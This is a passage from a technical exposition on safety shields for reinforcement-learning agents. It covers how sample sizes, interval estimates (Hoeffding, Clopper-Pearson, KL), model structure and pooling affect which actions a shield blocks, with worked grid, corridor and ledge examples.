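The example is extreme because the designer deliberately favours lucky pairs. Shares based on estimated derivatives would usually do less damage, but no inequality above covers them. The error resembles that of sampling until the interval looks narrow enough, except that the interval's share of the failure probability, rather than the time at which it is computed, depends on the data.

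Even the rule δ_i ∝ c_i/√n_i is harmless only if the designer fixed every n_i in advance, because when an agent collects samples by moving through the environment, its slips affect how many it gets for each pair.

One repair is to choose the shares and compute the intervals from separate data. In the running case, the designer could set aside 100 of the 1,000 attempts per pair to estimate the c_i and compute the intervals from the other 900. If the ten chosen pairs then get 0.09 of δ, their intervals are as narrow as they would be with 1,650 samples under equal shares, while the remaining intervals are as wide as they would be with 730. A hundred attempts give only rough estimates of the c_i, but these are good enough because an interval's width depends on its share only through a logarithm. If the designer can still choose where to collect the second sample, it is better to use the first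 to guide that choice as well.

The alternative is to fix the shares beforehand, using the graph, a simulator or data from an earlier version of the environment. This requires no new samples, and the designer can prepare for several possibilities. Suppose the goal could be in any of four places, and a different group of ten pairs matters for each. The designer can average the best splits for the four places. The average also adds up to δ, so the guarantee holds wherever the goal turns out to be. Each of the ten important pairs gets at least a quarter of its best share, which is 0.00225. Equal shares would require 1.46 times as many samples for each of these pairs.

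## Estimating fewer probabilities and pooling samples

Dividing the failure probability unequally does not change how many probabilities must be estimated. A designer who knows the environment's graph can often estimate fewer, and one who knows that several state-action pairs behave alike can pool their samples.

Meggendorfer and colleagues collected several ways to estimate fewer probabilities and proved that they work for finding the highest probability with which an agent can reach a goal. A shield instead needs the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state, for every action in every state, so some of these methods don't work for it.

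K affects interval widths only through a logarithm, so skipping a pair mainly saves that pair's samples. If 400 of the 1,000 pairs in the running example need no estimate, each of the other 600 needs 948 samples instead of 1,000 for the same Hoeffding width. The total number of samples falls by 43%, and 40 of those percentage points come from the 400 skipped pairs.

### Pairs whose outcome is certain

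K already counts no estimates for a pair with one successor and one estimate for a pair with two. The graph can also make estimates unnecessary for some pairs with several successors. If one action is certain to lead to the goal, the state has value 1 regardless of its other actions, so Meggendorfer and colleagues skip those.

This rule does not carry over to a shield. Suppose an agent stands on a platform, where it can wait or cross a plank from which it falls into a pit with probability 0.03. The platform's lowest risk ρ is 0 because the agent can wait forever. But the agent has to cross to do its work, so the shield has to compare the 0.03 with θ. Skipping the remaining actions in every state with a known ρ would leave the shield with no interval for crossing the plank.

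A shield has to apply the rule to state-action pairs. A pair needs no estimate if ρ is 0 for all its successors or 1 for all of them. The shield allows the action in the first case and blocks it in the second. The designer can find the states where ρ is 0 or 1 from the graph alone. To do so, the designer starts with all states that are not unsafe and repeatedly deletes any state in which every action has a successor outside the set. The remaining states have ρ = 0 and form the region in which the absolute shields of 2017 kept the agent. A state has ρ = 1 if no path leads from it to that region without passing through an unsafe state.

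### End components

An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, such that those actions never lead outside the set and the agent can use them to get from any state in the set to any other. It is maximal if no larger end component contains it.

Suppose two rooms share a door that sticks, so each attempt to pass through it succeeds with some unknown probability and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Whether that probability is 0.3 or 0.9, an agent that keeps trying eventually gets through. Both rooms therefore offer the same best chance of reaching a goal elsewhere, and there is no need to estimate how often the door sticks. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that changing the probabilities inside any end component does not change any state's value, as long as the same transitions remain possible, so only the actions that leave the component need estimates.

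The result is stronger for avoiding unsafe states, because the agent can stay in the two rooms forever. If neither room is unsafe, ρ is 0 in both. Every action in the component then has a risk of 0, and the shield can allow it without any data. An action that leaves the rooms, such as stepping onto the plank, still needs an estimate.

As with the charging dock, this holds only if the graph is right. One overlooked way to fall could raise the risk from 0 to 1.

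### Chains

A chain is a place where a state can be reached through only one state-action pair. Suppose an agent crossing a bridge slips with probability 0.04 and lands on a ledge that it can reach no other way. It then has to climb back, and falls into a pit with probability 0.04. The probability that a crossing ends in the pit is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. The designer could estimate the two probabilities separately, or estimate only their product from the fraction of crossings that end in the pit.

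Whether to estimate the product directly or its factors separately depends on how the samples arise. Suppose the agent starts before the bridge 1,000 times, slips 40 times and falls twice. At the running share of 0.0001, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for 2 falls in 1,000 crossings is 0.015. The separate limits are 0.070 for slipping and about 0.31 for falling after a slip, which is based on only 40 climbs, so their product is 0.022. Estimating the product directly gives the narrower interval and uses one share instead of two.

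If a simulator can place the agent on the ledge, the product of the two limits becomes lower than the direct limit. If 1,000 climbs from the ledge produce 40 falls, both limits are 0.070 and their product is 0.005, a third of the direct limit. Even 500 crossings and 500 climbs, the same total effort as before, give a product below 0.008. The product is lower because two events that each happen once in 25 attempts are easier to measure than one that happens once in 625. The sample calculations of Meggendorfer and colleagues don't reflect this difference because they require the same absolute precision for every estimated probability.

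Merging a chain preserves the lowest risk and the highest chance of success, but it removes the ledge from the model. If climbing is the only action there, the shield has no decision to make and loses nothing. If the agent could also wait for rescue, the shield needs the risk of each action after a slip, which the product doesn't provide. Even with the product limited to 0.015, the climb could fail a third of the time.

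The violation-budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues has the same requirement. It divides the remaining budget among the possible next states and must give each one at least its own worst-case risk. The designer therefore needs a bound for every state the agent can enter.

### Fragments, and when merging them backfires

Meggendorfer and colleagues extend the idea from one state to a region, which they call a fragment. An agent that enters the fragment chooses how it will act in every state inside, and the model moves it to an exit in a single step. The designer estimates the probability of each exit for each entrance and each way of acting. The fragment must not contain an end component, so that the agent always leaves.

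Suppose a corridor has ten cells and one entrance, and each move leads either to the next cell or into a pit. With one action per cell, the corridor needs ten estimates, or only one if it is treated as a fragment. With two actions per cell, there are 20 state-action pairs to estimate, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of acting, each with its own exit probability. Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend counting both and estimating whichever set is smaller.

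The shorter list of probabilities can still take longer to sample. Suppose a fragment has 20 cells, and in each the agent moves on with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the first cell. Reaching the end takes about two million steps on average and yields one sample. Someone who can start the agent in any cell could try each one 1,000 times in 20,000 steps. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out this problem and add that it doesn't arise in fragments without loops.

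The proof pairs each way of acting inside the fragment with a single step that has the same exit probabilities, so it works for the lowest risk as well as for the highest chance of reaching a goal. For a shield, the difficulty is again that the agent must decide everything at the entrance. A learning agent that chooses its next move in each cell can't use a model without those cells. Fragments suit regions where a fixed controller takes over, such as the final approach to a docking station.

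### What the structural steps saved

Meggendorfer and colleagues also evaluated these steps on 26 variants of nine models, using the same worst-case calculation as in their comparison of intervals. Each factor is how many times fewer samples a step needs than the standard method.

| Technique | Smallest factor | Average factor | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging end components | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.61 |
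| Merging chains | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| All model knowledge, with corrected Wilson intervals | 1.22 | 1.75 | 3.09 |
| The same, plus knowledge of the goal | 1.60 | 90.59 | 1,578.88 |

The paper reports an average factor of 1.00 for end components, but the factors it lists for the individual variants average 1.04. Only the Mars rover model has end components with more than one state, and merging them reduced the number of samples by factors of 1.43 and 1.61. Merging larger loops as fragments did not help in any model.

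The factor of 1.75 overstates the gain from structure because it includes the switch from Hoeffding's inequality to the corrected Wilson interval. Dividing out the effect of that switch for each variant leaves an average factor of about 1.35. A shield gains less than that, since much of the remaining improvement comes from merging chains.

Two thirds of the average in the last row comes from one variant, a Pac-Man model with a factor of 1,579. The median is about 5. The gain arises because many transitions do not matter for a single goal and a single starting state. A shield that must evaluate every action in every state can skip far fewer of them.

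Their second test used simulated runs and covered nine concrete properties. For each property, they ran the model from its initial state with randomly chosen actions, collecting 30 runs for every transition in the model. Their methods matched the standard method's precision using 2 to 134 times fewer runs, with a median factor of 14. The largest saving was on a protocol that devices use to choose network addresses, where their methods needed 455 runs to match the standard method's precision with 61,140.

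These factors are hard to transfer to a shield. Some compare intervals too wide to be useful in practice. For one property of a wireless network, the standard interval was 0.91 wide, and the factor of 14 measures how much sooner the new methods reached that width. The factors also include the gain from better intervals, and each property has only one figure, with no spread across repeated datasets.

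### One slip probability for many pairs

The steps so far remove estimates from the list, while pooling lets several pairs share one. If the floor is equally slippery in fifty cells, an attempt in any of them has the same chance of slipping, so the designer can add up the counts and give all fifty pairs the same interval. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* calls this established method parameter tying. The paper pools only transitions that start in different states, because two successors of the same pair are counted from the same attempts, and each attempt reaches only one of them.

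In the running case, 50 pairs per shared parameter leave 20 slip probabilities to estimate, each from 50,000 attempts instead of 1,000. Hoeffding's width falls from

√(ln(2 × 1,000/0.1)/(2 × 1,000)) = 0.070 to √(ln(2 × 20/0.1)/(2 × 50,000)) = 0.0077,

which is about 9 times narrower. The pooled samples contribute a factor of √50 ≈ 7.1, and the smaller K contributes 1.3. Without pooling, the same width would take 83 times as many samples per pair. If a single slip probability governed all 1,000 pairs, the interval would be about 57 times narrower.

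With a slip frequency of 0.04, pooling lowers the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the slip probability from 0.070 to 0.0425. In the slippery grid, the risk of moving right from B2 equals the slip probability, so pooling on this scale would bring the upper limit on that risk below θ = 0.05.

Pooling helps most in cells that the agent rarely enters. A pair with 40 attempts has a Hoeffding width of 0.35 on its own, but after pooling its interval is as narrow as the other pairs'. Even a pair that the agent has never tried gets an interval. If the pooled interval misses the true probability, it is wrong for fifty pairs at once, but the guarantee already allows for this because δ limits the chance of any miss, however many pairs it affects.

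### Parameters that appear in different formulas

Pooling requires identical probabilities, but other known relations between probabilities can also tighten their intervals. Suppose the slip probability is p on dry ice and 2p on wet ice, and the data give intervals of 0.03 to 0.05 for dry ice and 0.08 to 0.12 for wet ice. The wet-ice interval implies that p is between 0.04 and 0.06. Combining this with the dry-ice interval puts p between 0.04 and 0.05, which narrows the wet-ice interval to 0.08 to 0.10. This uses no extra failure probability, because the new intervals contain the true values whenever both original intervals do.

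*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* does this for any number of parameters. Its main example is a rover on Mars that receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command gets through is a weighted sum of the two channels' reliabilities, with known weights that depend on the rover's position, so each position provides an interval for a different combination of the same two unknowns. The method first pools samples from transitions whose probabilities have the same formula, and divides δ equally among the distinct formulas. It then treats the intervals as constraints on the parameters and finds the smallest and largest value each formula can take under them. For weighted sums, this takes two linear programs per formula. For products of parameters, the method first replaces the constraints with slightly looser linear ones.

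The result is again an interval MDP, so a designer can compute a shield from it as before. The model still allows p to differ between cells, although the true p is the same everywhere. If slipping is dangerous in some cells and helpful in others, the worst case combines a large p in the former with a small p in the latter, which overestimates the risk. Requiring the same p in every cell would remove this overestimate, but finding the best policy is then NP-hard in general, so no known method solves it efficiently for all models.

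The experiments compare how tightly the method and pooling alone bound the performance of one fixed policy, using 100,000 simulated runs of each model and a confidence of 99.9%. In a model of aircraft avoiding a collision, with 73,033 transitions but only 721 distinct formulas, pooling alone bounded the probability of success between 0.67 and 0.81. Combining the constraints narrowed this to between 0.72 and 0.77. In a Mars rover model with a million transitions and 643 formulas, pooling alone gave no useful guarantee, with a range of 0 to 0.80, because many formulas differed slightly and so had few samples each. Combining the constraints narrowed the range to between 0.49 and 0.52. The method becomes slow when there are many formulas, and with 185,209 of them it did not finish within two hours.

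### Factored models

An environment often consists of parts that develop separately. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) gives the example of a network administrator whose machines each work or fail. Whether a machine fails next depends only on its own condition and that of its neighbours.

Suppose there are ten machines with one neighbour each. The network has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and for each action the flat model has up to about a million possible transitions. The factored model needs four probabilities per machine, one for each combination of its own condition and its neighbour's, or 40 in total. K is much smaller, but the larger gain is in the samples. Each simulation step adds one observation for every machine, which counts towards one of that machine's four cases, whereas in the flat model the same step adds a single observation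 to one of 1,024 states.

The designer divides δ among the separate probabilities and then has to recombine the intervals, because the probability of a joint outcome is the product of the probabilities of its parts. The simplest way is to multiply the lower limits and the upper limits, but this allows distributions that no pair of parts could produce. In one example, the first part has its first outcome with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and the second part with probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The multiplied limits allow the four joint outcomes to have probabilities 0.18, 0.14, 0.24 and 0.44. But the second part would then have its first outcome with probability 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42, which exceeds its limit of 0.3.

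Schnitzer, Abate and Parker therefore constrain each product with four linear inequalities in its two factors, called McCormick envelopes. On seven models, multiplying the limits made the guaranteed value 8% to 36% worse than the exact worst case, while the envelopes matched it to the precision shown. The envelopes took longer to compute than multiplying the limits, 44 seconds instead of 6 on an aircraft model, but the exact calculation took 42 minutes.

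In a learning experiment on the aircraft model, the flat method needed a million simulated runs to reach a given guarantee. Factored learning needed 300,000 runs with L1 balls, 100,000 with intervals whose limits were multiplied, and 60,000 with the envelopes, so the method of recombining the parts changed the number of runs by up to a factor of five. The guarantees concern the value of a learned policy at 99.99% confidence, but the construction of the uncertainty sets doesn't depend on that goal, so the same sets can bound the risk of each action for a shield.

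### Safety abstractions

A shield can also ignore anything that doesn't affect safety. Suppose a robot moves among 250 positions with four actions in each, and carries any combination of four parcels. The full model has 4,000 states and 16,000 state-action pairs. If the parcels don't affect how the robot slips, the shield only needs the 1,000 pairs of position and action. Each pair pools the samples from all 16 parcel combinations. If the data are spread evenly, Hoeffding's width shrinks by a factor of 4 from the extra samples and a further factor of 1.13 from the smaller K.

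Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call such a reduced model a safety abstraction. They compute the shield on the abstraction and let the agent learn in the full environment. That environment can have infinitely many states as long as the abstraction is finite. They prove that if the learned intervals contain the abstraction's true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield meets the safety requirement in the full environment.

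The proof that the shield also allows a nearly optimal safe policy needs the stronger condition that the full history can be recovered from the abstract one. Suppose one parcel in ten is valuable, and the agent takes a shortcut with a risk of 0.2 only when carrying a valuable one. Its total risk is 0.02, below θ = 0.05. But the abstraction omits the parcel's value, and the shield has no estimate of how often parcels are valuable. It has to limit the shortcut as if every parcel were valuable, so the agent can't follow this safe policy.

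### When the similarity is false

A pooled interval's guarantee depends on the pairs being alike, and δ does not cover the chance that they aren't. Suppose 49 of the 50 pairs in a group slip with probability 0.02, but the last has a broken tile and slips with probability 0.08. After 1,000 attempts at each, the pooled frequency is about 0.021 and the interval runs from 0.019 to 0.023. If a slip leads into the pit, a shield with θ = 0.05 allows the move over the broken tile almost every time. The pair's own 1,000 attempts would have given an interval from about 0.05 to 0.12, and the shield would have blocked the move. More data makes the pooled interval narrower without moving it closer to 0.08.

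Pooling over time can fail in the same way. Schnitzer and colleagues certify a drone in changing wind that can take a short route between obstacles on calm days but needs a detour in strong wind. If it drifts off course with probability 0.02 on four calm days out of five and 0.10 on the windy fifth, the pooled frequency is 0.036, which is correct for a randomly chosen day but too low by a factor of almost three on a windy one.

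In factored models, the corresponding mistake is to assume that parts fail independently. Two brakes that each fail with probability 0.04 fail together with probability 0.0016 if they are independent. If both depend on the same power supply, the probability that they fail together could be as high as 0.04. Even narrow intervals for the separate brakes would not reveal this.

The data can sometimes show that an assumption is false. If no parameter values satisfy all the intervals at once, *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* treats this as evidence against the assumed structure, since it happens with probability at most δ when the structure is correct. But the method pools the samples of pairs with identical formulas before it looks for contradictions, so the broken tile's count is added to the total and no contradiction can arise. To detect the broken tile, the designer has to compute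 a separate interval for each pair first and check whether all fifty share a value.

With 1,000 attempts per pair, the intervals would not all overlap, because the broken tile's starts at about 0.05 and a typical pair's ends at about 0.043. With 200 attempts per pair, all fifty intervals overlap in almost every dataset, but the pooled interval ends at 0.026. Pooling can therefore give false confidence when there are too few samples for the separate intervals to show that the pairs differ.

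If the check fails, the paper recommends falling back on the intervals learned directly from the samples. These must be computed without pooling, since the pooled intervals rest on the assumption that failed. A designer can prepare both sets of intervals in advance by giving each set half of δ, which widens the pooled Hoeffding intervals in the running case by only 6%.

The designer can also make the weaker assumption that the fifty pairs are analogous rather than identical, meaning that their slip probabilities differ by at most Δ. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require equal probabilities, so the pooled frequency is still close to the average of the fifty, and each pair's probability lies within Δ of that average. An interval of width 0.0077 + Δ around the pooled frequency is then valid for every pair. With Δ = 0.01, it is about a quarter as wide as a pair's own interval, which has width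 0.070. To cover the broken tile, Δ would have to be about 0.06, which gives a width of 0.068, almost no improvement.

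## How interval width becomes blocked actions

The shield turns the intervals into one number per state-action pair, the worst-case risk, and compares it with a threshold or a budget, regardless of how the designer obtained the intervals. Interval width affects the agent only through this number. A width that adds little risk to a single action can add a large risk along a path or inside a loop.

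### The worst case for a single pair

Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe a model with uncertain probabilities as a game. The agent picks an action, and an imaginary opponent called nature picks the transition probabilities from those the model permits. In an interval MDP, nature chooses separately for every state-action pair and wants the average risk to be as high as possible. Two steps find its choice:

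1. Give every successor the lower end of its interval.
2. Hand out the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous successor and filling each one up to its upper end before moving to the next, until the total is 1.

No other choice is worse, because under any other distribution nature could still move some probability from a safer successor to a more dangerous one.

Suppose a move can end in a pit, on a ledge from which the risk of falling is 0.1, or in a safe cell:

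| Successor | Risk | Observed frequency | Interval | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit | 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ledge | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Safe cell | 0 | 0.82 | 0.78 to 0.86 | 0.78 |

The lower ends add up to 0.89, which leaves 0.11 to assign. The worst case adds 0.04 to the pit, which brings it to its upper end, and the other 0.07 to the ledge, so the safe cell stays at its lower end. The worst-case risk is 0.05 + 0.17 × 0.1 = 0.067, so a shield with θ = 0.05 blocks the move, although the observed frequencies give a risk of 0.045. Setting both the pit and the ledge to their upper ends would give a risk of 0.07, but then the probabilities would add up to at least 1.03.

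With two successors, nature simply uses the upper end for the more dangerous one.

### From one pair to the whole model

The successors' risks are themselves unknown, so the computation has to repeat the step for all states. Let β(s) be the current estimate of the worst-case risk from state s. It is 1 in unsafe states and starts at 0 everywhere else. Each round replaces it by

min over a of max over P of Σ P(s′) · β(s′),

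where P ranges over the distributions that the intervals of (s, a) permit, and the sum runs over the successors s′. The minimum is the agent's choice and the maximum is nature's. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) calls this interval value iteration. Since the true ranking of the states is unknown at the start, the algorithm ranks them anew in every round by their current estimates. The estimates converge.

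On the slippery grid, suppose each of the six moves has 1,000 attempts with 40 slips. Hoeffding's inequality then puts the upper end of every slip probability at 0.110. The computation gives these results:

| Move | True risk | Worst-case risk | Worst case at most 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from A1 | 0.003 | 0.026 | yes |
| Right from A2 | 0.002 | 0.012 | yes |
| Right from B1 | 0.078 | 0.209 | no |
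| Up from B1 | 0.043 | 0.133 | no |
| Right from B2 | 0.040 | 0.110 | no |
| Up from B2 | 0.042 | 0.121 | no |

Five of the six moves satisfy θ = 0.05 with exact probabilities, but only the two moves in the upper row do with these intervals. If the slip frequency stays at 0.04, the move right from B2 passes after about 50,000 attempts per pair, the move up from B2 after about 81,000, and the move up from B1 after about 142,000. The move up from B1 takes the most data because its true risk is closest to the threshold. The KL interval reduces the number of attempts it needs to about 24,000 per pair.

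The computation can also understate the risk, because its estimates start at 0 and rise, so stopping early leaves them too low. Suppose that under nature's choice an agent escapes from a state with probability 10⁻⁷ per attempt, falls into the pit with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise stays. The risk of falling is then 0.5. The first round raises the estimate from 0 to only 10⁻⁷, so a program that stops once the changes drop below 10⁻⁶ would stop there and report a risk of 10⁻⁷.

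A shield needs an upper bound on the worst-case risk. If another round of iteration does not raise β in any state, then β is at least the worst-case risk in every state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shield on any β that passes this test. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the same idea. It iterates from below until the values seem to have settled, adds a small constant to all of them, and checks that another round lowers the result in every state. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead sets aside the states whose outcome is certain, then keeps both a lower and an upper value for each remaining state from the start of the iteration.

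### The threshold test and its fallback

The shield that compares each action's worst-case risk with θ has no memory, so it blocks the same actions in a state however the agent got there. Galesloot and colleagues' guarantee for this shield assumes that every state has at least one action that passes.

That assumption often fails, even when every probability is known. An action's risk is an average over its successor states, so a safe action can, rarely, lead to a state where no action is safe. On the grid, moving right from A2 has a worst-case risk of 0.012, but a slip takes the agent to B2, where it must still act even though no move passes the test.

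Galesloot and colleagues use the same fallback as Brorholt and colleagues, which allows all actions within a margin κ of the safest one. They set κ between 0.01 and 0.05 depending on the environment. With κ = 0.01, the fallback allows only one move in each cell of the lower row, up from B1 and right from B2. Moving up from B2 falls outside the margin by less than 0.001, although its true risk is only 0.0015 higher than that of moving right.

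Unequal sample sizes can make the fallback choose the more dangerous action. Suppose two actions each lead into the pit if the agent slips. The agent slips with probability 0.04 on the first action and has tried it 10,000 times, so the action's Hoeffding upper end is 0.062. It slips with probability 0.02 on the second and has tried it 1,000 times, so the upper end is 0.090. Neither action passes the test, and the fallback allows only the first, although the agent is twice as likely to slip on it. If the agent gathers its data while the shield is active, it then collects more samples of that action.

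Brorholt and colleagues observed something like this in a simulation of an aircraft avoiding another plane, where their shield mostly used the fallback. The agent settled early on an imperfect route, the shield came to rate that route as safer than less explored ones, and later shields kept the agent on it. Rebuilding the shield more often made this worse. The final policy was unsafe in 12.9% of runs when they rebuilt the shield every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0% when they rebuilt it every 2,000. These shields used an interval estimator without a statistical guarantee, but the mechanism only requires that intervals shrink with data.

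### Budgets instead of thresholds

The threshold test asks the same question in every state, however unlikely the agent was to get there. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues carries a violation budget instead. The run starts with the tolerated risk as its budget, here 0.05. With each action, the agent also announces how much budget it will have in each possible next state. The shield accepts the announcement if two conditions hold:

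- Every next state gets at least its own worst-case risk.
- The average announced budget, under the probabilities that nature finds worst, is at most the current budget.

The agent may also randomize over several such choices, in which case the second condition applies to their average.

On the grid, the agent starts in A1 with a failure budget of 0.05 and chooses to move right. Cell A2 needs a budget of at least 0.012. If the agent gives it exactly that, B1 can get up to 0.355, because the worst-case probability of a slip is 0.110. If the agent slips into B1, it may move right from there, since that move's worst-case risk of 0.209 is within B1's budget. A threshold shield blocks this move even with exact probabilities. But an agent that always moves right has a total worst-case risk of 0.034 from the start, below the budget of 0.05. The threshold shield is too strict here because it doesn't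 account for how rarely the agent reaches B1.

No agent that obeys this shield exceeds the tolerated risk under any model in the family. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if β is the exact worst-case risk, then for every policy that is safe under all these models, the shield permits a policy that earns at least as much reward. The remaining loss of permissiveness then comes entirely from the intervals, because the shield excludes policies that are safe in the true environment but unsafe in some other model the data cannot rule out.

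This only appears to contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues that no shield can in general both keep every agent safe and leave every safe policy unchanged. The theorem covers every tolerated risk strictly between 0 and 1, and an environment with five states and no loops is enough to prove it. If the tolerated risk is 0, the absolute shields of 2017 do both. In the coin example, where the tolerated risk is 0.5, the shield's decision depends only on what has happened so far and the action the agent proposes now. If the coin lands on one side and the agent proposes the fatal action, the shield has no information about whether the agent would also have taken it on the other side.

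The violation budget supplies this information. Before the coin lands, the agent has to announce a budget of 1 for one side and 0 for the other, or some split in between. It cannot give 1 to both sides. This gives the agent more to decide. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a heuristic to choose the budgets in their experiments.

The wider the interval, the less the agent can do with its budget. If the shield estimates the coin from 1,000 throws, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of each side between 0.43 and 0.57. If the agent gives one side a budget of 1, the worst-case average is now 0.57, which exceeds the limit of 0.5. The agent can announce at most 0.88 for that side, so it can take the fatal action there with probability at most 0.88 instead of 1.

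Heck and colleagues keep the simpler kind of shield and weaken one of its two promises. They propose three versions:

- An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever the run did not go. It never blocks a safe policy, but in the coin example it allows both fatal actions.
- A pessimistic shield assumes the opposite. It is always safe, and in the coin example it allows neither.
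- A saturated shield is safe and cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. It may allow the fatal action on one side, and it then has to block it on the other.

An environment usually has many saturated shields. To approach one, Heck and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's choices and add each one that keeps the shield safe. The result depends on the order of the log. They also prove that extending the shield in the middle of a run can allow an unsafe policy even if each shield along the way is safe, so the designer must keep the shield fixed during a run.

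On a small drone-delivery model, with a reward-seeking agent and a tolerated risk of 0.2, a shield that allowed only the safest actions left 21% of the agent's choices unchanged. A shield built from the log left 66% unchanged, and the version without memory left 24% unchanged. All three kept the risk at or below 0.2. The shields were computed from exact probabilities, so their design alone can account for a threefold difference in permissiveness before any interval widens.

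### Small errors add up along a path

Suppose an agent crosses a corridor of 20 cells and falls into a pit with probability 0.001 in each. The true risk of the crossing is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or 2%, so a shield with θ = 0.05 should allow it. Suppose the designer has 20,000 attempts per cell, 20 of which ended in the pit, and gives each cell the running share of 0.0001. Hoeffding's width is then 0.0157. For a single action this would be a narrow interval. Here it is 16 times the probability it surrounds, and nature can use the upper end, 0.0167, in all 20 cells. The worst-case risk is

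1 − (1 − 0.0167)²⁰ ≈ 0.29,

and the shield blocks the corridor. With the same data, the KL interval ends at 0.0023, which gives a worst-case risk of 4.6%, and the shield allows it.

To keep the crossing at 5%, the upper end in each cell must be at most 0.00256. The width may therefore be no more than 0.00156. The next table shows how the required data depend on the length of the corridor if the true risk of the whole crossing stays at 2%:

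| Cells | Slip probability per cell | Attempts per cell, Hoeffding | Attempts per cell, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 5,500 | 820 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 2.0 million | 16,000 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 51 million | 80,000 |

The total width has to stay the same, so the width allowed per cell shrinks like 1/H, where H is the number of cells. With Hoeffding's inequality, the number of attempts needed per cell is proportional to the inverse square of that width, so it grows like H². The KL interval is also narrower when the slip probability in each cell is smaller, so its number of attempts per cell grows only like H. For the 20-cell corridor, the Clopper-Pearson interval needs about 13,000 attempts per cell.

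Pooling has limited benefit if the designer keeps Hoeffding's inequality. If all 20 cells are equally slippery, the pooled estimate uses 400,000 attempts, but the worst-case risk is still 8.7%.

Part of the amplification arises because the interval MDP allows all 20 slip probabilities to be at their upper ends at once. Estimation errors in separate cells are independent, so they partly cancel, and a dataset with unusually few slips in all 20 cells is far less likely than one with unusually few in a single cell. Counting only how many complete crossings end in the pit reduces the corridor to the one-cell problem in the first row of the table, which needs 820 crossings, compared with about 16,000 with one interval per cell. But counting whole crossings works only if the shield has no decisions to make along the way, as with any merged chain.

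The optimality theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues contains the same product of error and length. Let η be the largest distance between a true distribution and any distribution in the learned model, measured as the greatest difference in the probability of any group of successors. Let H be an upper limit on the expected number of steps until the run is either unsafe or safe for good, and κ the margin by which some policy stays below the tolerated risk in the worst case. (This κ has nothing to do with the fallback margin.) Apart from a term for computing β only approximately, the possible loss of reward is proportional to

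ηH / (κ + ηH).

Halving the error therefore only offsets a doubling of the path length. When ηH equals κ, the bound already permits a loss of half the possible range of returns, so it gives little information about how much return the agent actually loses because of the shield.

### Loops

A loop can make the path very long in the worst case even if it is short in reality. Suppose the agent stands on an icy ledge and tries to climb off. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.05, ends in the pit with probability 0.001, and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The agent keeps trying, and its risk is the probability of falling divided by the probability of leaving the ledge at all,

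0.001 / (0.05 + 0.001) ≈ 0.02.

The worst case combines the largest possible probability of falling with the smallest possible probability of escape. Suppose the designer observes 50 escapes and 1 fall in 1,000 attempts, and each interval is allotted a failure probability of 0.0001. Hoeffding's interval for the escape probability runs from below 0 to 0.12, and the upper end for the fall probability is 0.071. If the true escape probability were 0, the agent would stay on the ledge until it fell, so the worst-case risk is 1.

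Brorholt et al. and Galesloot et al. never let the lower end of an interval drop to 0, because the transition is known to exist from the graph. They use a small constant instead, which Brorholt et al. set to 10⁻⁸. Here that changes the risk from 1 to 0.9999999. The constant matters more when the agent must also reach a target, as in the specification of Galesloot et al. If an escape probability could be 0, nature could keep the agent on a perfectly safe ledge forever, and the shield would count that as a failure.

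Clopper-Pearson intervals help a great deal, but the worst-case risk is still too high at 0.31, because the escape probability could be as low as 0.027 and the fall probability as high as 0.012. To reduce the risk to 0.05, the designer needs about 2.1 million attempts with Hoeffding's inequality and about 21,000 with the KL interval. These numbers are close to those for the 20-cell corridor because the agent makes about 20 attempts on average before it leaves the ledge.

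The designer can also get a tighter bound from the same data. Staying on the ledge for one more attempt does not affect the agent's risk, so the designer only needs to estimate how often the agent falls when it leaves. In the example, 51 attempts ended the loop and one of them was a fall. A single Clopper-Pearson interval for this proportion has an upper end of 0.22, compared with 0.31 from two separate intervals. With the KL interval, about 15,500 attempts are enough for a worst-case risk of 0.05. This is the chain of two-way choices again, where the first is whether the agent left and the second is whether it fell.

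The trick removes a state's transitions to itself but doesn't directly handle longer loops, for which general bounds are extremely weak. If every transition has probability at least p_min and the agent can leave from every state, it leaves within |S| steps with probability at least p_min^|S|. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* derives an upper bound on total reward from this fact, finds that the bound is usually very large in practice, and uses its guess-and-check method instead. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a similar worst-case value for H, which is about 10²² steps for 15 states and a smallest probability of 0.04.

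### Looking only a few steps ahead

A designer can limit the amplification by having the shield check only whether the agent can stay safe for the next h steps. On the icy ledge, however uncertain the escape probability is, the worst-case risk over h attempts is at most 1 − (1 − u)^h, where u is the upper end of the interval for the fall probability. In the 20-cell corridor, a shield with h = 3 computes a worst-case risk of 4.9% using Hoeffding's inequality and allows the crossing.

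The same shortcut also makes the shield allow dangerous actions. With exact probabilities and h = 3, the shield would allow a corridor where the agent falls into the pit with probability 0.016 per cell, although 28% of crossings end in a fall.

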